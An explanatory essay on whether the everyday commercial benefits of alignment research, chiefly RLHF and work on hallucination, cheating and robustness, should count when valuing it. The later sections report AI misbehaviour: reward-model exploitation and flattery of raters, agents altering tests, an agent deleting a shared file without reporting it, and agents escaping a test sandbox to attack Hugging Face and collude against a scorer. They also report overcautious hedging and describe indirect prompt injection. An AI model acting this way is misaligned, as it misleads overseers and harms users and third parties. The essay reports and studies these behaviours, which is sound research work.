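# Everyday and commercial benefits of AI alignment research, and whether to count them

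## Alignment research, everyday AI products and why short-run benefits matter

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of it began as preparation for future systems powerful enough that a fault in their goals could be a disaster for everybody. Some of it has also improved products that people use every day. People who agree that this happened still disagree about whether to count the improvements when judging the research, and whether they count for or against it.

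In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote an algorithm that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. An evaluator watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, the robot could do a backflip without being given a definition of one. The researchers also spent two hours writing a definition by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the motive was safety: a slightly wrong definition of a goal can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour, so it would be better if people did not have to write one.

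Some years later OpenAI used the method on its large language model GPT-3, which had learned to predict how internet text continues rather than to do what a customer asks. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced more requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version trained further on people's judgements of its answers, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for developers who build on its systems. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company's alignment research had gone into a product.

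Developers train later chatbots in similar ways, so a parent who asks one the Moon question today gets an answer to read to the child. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had a longer-term reason for wanting such training. He said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that it matters more that AI systems follow their operators' intentions, including unstated ones, as the systems become more powerful and their decisions more consequential.

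### What the funders are paying for

Governments and philanthropists mostly fund alignment research for the kind of reason Sutskever gives. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) defines alignment as steering advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, "without unintentional or harmful behaviours". It announces a fund of about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants, which go to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body behind the fund, thinks current methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems, which might then operate in ways that nobody fully understands or can control.

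Private philanthropy spends more. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to pass $1 billion for 2026. Alignment research is only part of that portfolio, but the figures give an idea of how seriously some people take the danger.

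The danger here is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument for putting this risk first is based on the size of the future. If humanity might last for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing that future has enormous expected value, far more than the convenience of a better chatbot. Anyone who accepts this argument can leave short-run benefits out of the calculation with little effect on the result.

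### How much a cut in existential risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inference from a possibly vast future to a vast expected value. *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's Simple Model. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of existential catastrophe. Every such catastrophe is an extinction, so no value follows it.

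Humanity collects the value of this century only if it survives the century, which has probability 1 − r. It collects the value of the next century only if it survives both, which has probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore a geometric series:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad takes 20% per century as his pessimistic figure for r. Published estimates are similar. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction by the same date. At r = 20%, the formula gives v × 0.8/0.2 = 4v. The expected value of the whole future is therefore only four times that of one century, even though the model sets no limit on how long humanity can last.

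Now suppose that some research cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. If humanity survives this century, it has the century's own value v plus a future just like the one in the formula above, and v + v(1 − r)/r comes to v/r. The research changes only the probability of getting that far:

Without the research: (1 − r) × v/r

With the research: (1 − (1 − f)r) × v/r

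Difference: fr × v/r = fv

For a risk of 20% the numbers come out like this.

| Cut in this century's risk (f) | Risk after the cut | Chance of surviving the century | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 80% | 4.0v | – |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 4.1v | 0.1v |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 5.0v | 1.0v |

Even eliminating all of the century's risk gains only v. Surprisingly, the gain also doesn't depend on r, so halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. When the risk is higher, the research removes more percentage points of it (fr), but the future that each point protects (v/r) is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

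The gain fv is small only if f is small, because a century of all human life is worth a great deal. One millionth of a century is about 53 minutes. Removing a millionth of this century's existential risk would be a fine achievement for one research programme, and on the Simple Model it would be worth roughly as much as 53 more minutes of life for everybody. A popular product might rival that value if it saved a good share of humanity a few minutes a week. The comparison only indicates scale, since saving time is not the same as gaining life, but at that scale a side benefit could change the judgement of whether the programme was worth its money.

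People can adopt a short horizon for ethical reasons as well as because of risk. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) counted only the 7.6 billion people alive today, with an average of 32.5 years left to live. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, and that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce it from 1% to 0.99%. Using ranges around his inputs, he estimated a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. Lewis judged this good value compared with marginal health care spending in rich countries, but poor value compared with the best global health programmes. Counting a moderate side benefit can change how an intervention in this middle range ranks against others.

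### When the long future comes back

Thorstad's result holds up fairly well under some changes to the model. If the value of later centuries grows steadily, with the second worth twice the first, the third three times the first and so on, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If the research lowers the risk by 10% in every century, not just this one, it is worth about 0.56v.

Thorstad himself works out the large exception, which he calls the time of perils. In this scenario, risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% ever after, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v in the Simple Model. (A sentence in Thorstad's draft puts it at 160 centuries, but by his own formula and table that figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.) The perils have to be short,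 though. If they last twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4v. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only this weekend, he should put great effort into surviving it. If it lasts all year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to make the time he has as happy as possible.

Which of these people humanity resembles is disputed. Thorstad finds the arguments for an early drop in risk weak, but he sets aside the one most relevant to alignment, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that his conclusion requires near-certainty that risk will never fall close to zero. The arithmetic supports the objection. If the two-century story has a probability of only 10%, the expected gain from the same cut is 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or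 about 1.7v, seventeen times the Simple Model's figure.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, adds that even a constant risk might be well under 0.1% a year. A lower risk makes research that removes a fixed number of percentage points more valuable. On the Simple Model, removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Cutting the risk by a fraction f, however, is worth fv at any level of risk.

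The shorter the future being counted, the more the everyday benefits of alignment research matter to its total value. That future might be short because risk stays high, or because only people living now (or the next few generations) count. For someone who gives a long and safe future even a modest probability, the everyday benefits are a smaller part of the total, and someone confident of such a future can more or less ignore them.

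### Surpluses and side effects

A co-benefit is a good effect of an intervention that wasn't the reason for it. For example, a city that closes a coal plant to limit climate change also gets cleaner air. Similarly, if researchers developed training on human preferences to keep future AI under human direction, the parent's better answer about the Moon is a co-benefit of their work.

We can measure the benefit by adding consumer surplus and producer surplus. Suppose a user values an AI tool at $30 a month and pays $20 for it, and the company spends $15 to supply it. The user's consumer surplus, the tool's value to her minus the price, is $10. The company's producer surplus, the price minus the cost of supply, is $5. Together they are $15 better off, which is the difference between the tool's value to the user and the cost of supplying it. The $20 payment is a transfer from the user to the company,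 so it doesn't add to the total.

Now suppose alignment research makes the tool more dependable, so that it is worth $34 to her. If the price stays the same, her surplus rises by $4 and the company's revenue doesn't change. If the company raises the price to $23, she gains $1 and the company gains $3. The research adds $4 of value either way, so sales figures are a poor guide to how much good it did.

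A sale may affect people other than the buyer and seller, and a gain or harm to them is called an external effect. If the improved tool also does $5 of extra harm a month to third parties, the improvement leaves the world $1 a month worse off, even though the user and the company are both pleased with it.

### The question

If someone judges alignment research over a short time horizon and accepts that it has made AI products more useful, should they count the gains to users and companies as well as the reduction in existential risk?

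One view is that these benefits should count because they help living people, whatever the researchers' motive was. Another is that they should be discounted, because companies wanted products that follow instructions and would have done the work anyway, so the research only made the improvement arrive sooner. A third is that the usefulness is harmful, because more useful AI attracts money and talent and so brings forward the dangerous systems that alignment researchers worry about.

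## What training on human preferences did for AI products

All three views assume that alignment research has made AI products more useful. The best-documented case is preference-based fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on judgements of which answers are better. People usually make these judgements, but another AI model can make them instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form, and OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

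### How the training works

RLHF starts with a model that has learned to predict text. Developers usually train it first on thousands of good answers written by people, called demonstrations, so that it at least attempts what a user asks. Then they collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same request and a paid rater picks the best. Picking the best answer is easier than scoring each one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

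The next step is to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The raters never said what the scores should be, only which answer they preferred, so the training looks for scores that make the raters' choices likely. For each pair of answers it tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

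The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%.

| r(better) − r(worse) | Predicted chance of the choice the rater made | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

In the first row, the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and the loss is about four times as large as for the same gap in the right direction. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic, with a lead of about 174 points equivalent to a gap of 1.

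The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The language model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide much more training.

The reward model only imitates the raters, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a chatbot against only one of the two. For about the first 150,000 training samples, the chatbot's scores from both reward models rose by similar amounts. After that, the model used in training gave it higher scores than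 the other, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting errors in the model it was trained against.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the language model moves away from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14, so training favors a change that large only if the answer scores noticeably higher than the alternatives. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the penalty also deters the model from collapsing into a single kind of answer.

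*InstructionCP* (2024) describes two later, simpler methods. Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, trains the language model on preference pairs without first training a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from 2024, needs only a judgment of whether each individual answer is desirable.

### From simulated robots to a product

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, had alignment in mind from the start. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that he thought the simplest plausible way to align powerful AI was for people to evaluate what it does, perhaps with help from other AI, and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He wanted researchers to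 work on those problems, but before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human evaluations was too expensive to be practical.

So he set out to show that it was practical. He considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive. The backflip came out of this project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a program most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried, using between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback per task. People judged less than 1% of what the program did.

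A mid-2017 prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team to work on language in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019. For that project, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose among continuations of passages from books. When the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its text to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerful writing and 86% for vivid description. Training on four times as many choices made no clear difference.

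Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 of the raters' choices, the model had become a "smart copier" that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, so the model may have learned to copy because of that shortcut.

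For its next project, OpenAI gave raters closer instruction and regular feedback, and used larger models. Stiennon and colleagues trained these models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

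By then Christiano thought RLHF was ready for products. Some of the team began applying it to products, and their effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. He thinks somebody would have developed RLHF eventually anyway.

### InstructGPT

To build InstructGPT, Lowe's team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most of the requests they worked on came from customers who had tried an earlier version. For the test, the contractors compared answers to requests from customers whose data had not been used in training.

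The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a developer could get answers that raters liked better with about a hundredth of the computation. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had not contributed to the training, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, so the model had not simply learned the first group's particular preferences.

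The improvement also took little computation. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This strengthens the case for alignment research if users' gains count, but it also means companies have an ordinary commercial reason to do the research.

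### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance that developers give up, or the extra cost they bear, to make a system aligned. If alignment improves performance, the tax is negative. InstructGPT paid a tax on several benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's skills. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when they saw no worked examples first (higher is better):

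| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with GPT-3's training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or sums) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Plain RLHF cut the model's SQuADv2 score by about a third. The team then kept training the model to predict ordinary text while it learned from the reward model (last column). This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It did little for DROP, where training on demonstrations alone had already caused most of the loss. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the version also trained on ordinary text matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within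 two points of it on DROP, so the model still had much of the skill it seemed to have lost.

Anthropic's results were more favourable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the company, found that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Some raters asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which trained the reward model to give such answers lower scores.

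Training on human preferences made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest models did better when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. The largest models also improved modestly at writing Python code, although the comparisons used in training contained hardly any code. Putting a couple of examples in the prompt worked slightly better than the training did.

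The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested general knowledge, common sense and trivia but left out the reading and translation tests on which InstructGPT's scores had fallen most. InstructGPT's final version also improved on HellaSwag, which both teams used. Anthropic's large models may well have become worse at skills that nobody measured.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, uses RLHF as an example of alignment work that improves performance, and points out that all the leading developers use it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. A reader replied that a model would probably be even more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness. Anthropic's data support this: raters who looked only at helpfulness preferred models trained for helpfulness alone, though those models were also much easier to provoke into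 harmful answers. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems worthwhile for its performance alone, but training it to refuse harmful ones makes it somewhat less useful to the user. Much of the benefit of refusals goes to third parties, so it wouldn't show up in a customer satisfaction survey.

### Other costs to users

Too much caution can make a product annoying. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much training for harmlessness and partly fixed it by training on more requests for ordinary help.

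InstructGPT similarly tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their instructions to raters, which told them to reward humility.

RLHF also makes answers less varied. When Anthropic's researchers had models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", those trained with RLHF were less than a tenth as likely as the original models to use a gendered word. Less variety hardly matters to someone who wants one correct answer, but it matters more for brainstorming and for writing stories or other text, which together made up more than half of the customer requests in InstructGPT's data.

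Preference training can also make models less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its final training, which included RLHF, and less so afterwards. Raters may make this worse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models can get better ratings by sounding confident when they are wrong. Raters can also reward flattery, or actions that only look successful. The same paper describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, because this looked the same as grasping on the raters' screens.

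### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now also use reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a model of people's preferences, supplies the reward. The program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train R1, released in January 2025. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, while reward models based on preferences scored answers to everyday requests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

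A program can check a sum, but it can't check whether an account of the Moon landing suits a six-year-old. Preference training still helps with clarity, tone and the handling of harmful requests, while recent progress in mathematics and coding probably owes more to training on tasks that a program can check. The leading companies publish little about how they combine the two. The large gains that raters saw in 2022 are therefore weak evidence of how much of a current product's value comes from preference training.

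### Separating the technique from the product

Even for 2022 the share is uncertain, because it depends on what users would have had instead. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but it beat GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt in only 71%, and it beat a version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations in 73%. Under the reward model's formula, these win rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.7, 0.9 and 1.0. On that scale, either of the cheaper substitutes would have provided between 40% and 50% of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3.

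Christiano wrote that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He credits its success mainly to the chat format, easy access and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. When a reader objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably in between.

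The raters' choices don't measure how much the difference was worth to users. A slight improvement that everybody notices would win nearly every comparison, while a large one that matters only for some requests might win 60%. Studies of users come closer to measuring value, because they can record how much time people save or what they would pay. But they usually compare people who have an AI product with people who don't, so they measure the combined effect of the underlying model, the interface and all of the training.

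A company could measure the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a product that differ only in their preference training. Few published studies do anything like this, so anyone estimating RLHF's monetary value has to assume how much of the product's value comes from it.

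## What work on false answers, cheating and robustness did for AI products

Training on human preferences leaves some faults that matter a great deal to users, because raters can prefer the accurate answer only if they notice that the other one is wrong. A chatbot may state something false with complete confidence. An agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) may cheat on its task or obey a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. Researchers have worked on all three faults, some to prevent disasters and others to make a better product.

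### Why language models make things up

A hallucination is a confident, plausible and false statement by a language model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

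Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof turns the language model into a judge of truth, which counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then imagine testing the judge on a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each. Apart from two corrections that are usually small, the result is:

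share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong

Spelling follows patterns, so the judge does well on it, and language models rarely misspell words. But knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's, so a model can reliably get a birthday right only if the training text contained it.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the text by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will not have appeared in the training text. After the first stage of training, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times,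 and models rarely get them wrong.

Models also hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in their training data. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most books and articles get several mentions because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a product could avoid many of these errors by looking references up.

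### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that declines to answer has none. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to pick versions that guess.

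Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring. The examiner picks a threshold, t, for how sure a model should be before it answers. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, and should decline. The same model should answer when the threshold is lower:

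| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | decline |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that the model can match its caution to the stakes. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry does more damage than one about an acronym.

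OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much the scoring matters. It compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table apply the scoring rule to the published percentages:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Average score with no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
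| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

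Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would put a developer off a simple remedy. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice, and declined if their two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report with and without a penalty:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
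|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by only 7. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, using the two answers improved every model's score. This was true even when the penalty was zero, in which case the model picked the better answer instead of declining.

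The remedy requires running the model three times for each question, twice to answer and once to compare the answers. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties could still be too bold or too cautious in ordinary use.

### Whether false answers are becoming rarer

Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early language models. The lowest recent figure for a leading model comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

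Evaluators define hallucination rates differently. If the 4.2% is a share of all questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a false answer to about one in 24. Some evaluators instead count false answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right. By that definition, it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%). Either figure is far below the 28% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA a year earlier. The two tests use different questions, so the exact size of the drop is unclear, and the best model's rate is a poor guide to the rates of the cheaper models that many people use.

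Some scoreboards have moved towards what Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience in its main index of model ability, although accuracy on the same test gets 10%. In November 2026 it also changed the main score in a separate index, for models that make decisions, so that confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Two of the tests in that index let a model decline to answer.

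A lower rate of false answers doesn't guarantee less total harm. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More lawyers were probably using AI, and people may also have become better at spotting invented citations. In one case, attorneys cited 15 nonexistent cases and submitted eight fabricated quotations, and the sanctions came to more than $110,000. False citations also waste the time of judges and opposing lawyers, who didn't choose to use the product.

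### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also fail by cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. For instance, an agent asked to fix software so that it passes its tests may alter the tests instead, and the programmer then pays for a repair that only appears to have been made.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

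| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are rough estimates. Faisal reports that the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. Large differences could decide whether a product is worth using. Suppose an honestly finished task is worth $20 to a company, and a cheat that nobody notices at first costs $100 to fix. If the agent cheats on a share c of tasks, the average task is worth 20(1 − c) − 100c dollars, or 20 − 120c. That comes to about $19 at a cheating rate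 of 0.8%, $10 at 8.0%, and a loss of $55 at 62.8%. In this example, the agent is worth using only if it cheats on fewer than one task in six.

A company's own work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, and other tests give different rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Its cybersecurity tasks ask a model to find a string of text hidden in a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

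Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more in a team. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a low cheating rate for a single agent may make a product look more reliable than it is.

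User complaints give some idea of the harm done when agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into categories. Overeager behaviour appeared in 43% of them, destructive actions in 17%, and reward hacking in the narrow sense in only 6%. In about four fifths of the reports, the user suffered no real damage or a loss that could be recovered, but 17% described a loss that was hard to recover and 3% described irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did as they asked, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

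Cheating can also hurt people who never bought the product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer.

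### Robustness to hostile inputs

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Many AI products now have to read material written by strangers. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email may open a message containing text written to look like an instruction to send private files. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A person would usually see that the sender has no right to give that instruction, but a language model receives its user's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text.

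Testers can look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers then train the model to respond properly to them, and the testers attack the new version. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from, so that the user's request outranks anything in an attachment or on a web page. Ordinary software controls can add protection, for instance by limiting the assistant to a few folders or requiring the user's approval before it sends money.

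Finding hostile inputs takes a lot of people. In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan (2025) held a public contest to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success, so this is a fairly cheap way to discover how models fail.

Leading models now resist most attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's own figures for a model from October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of attempts hidden in material that it read. The second figure overstates the protection against an attacker who can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9713¹⁵, or about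 35%.

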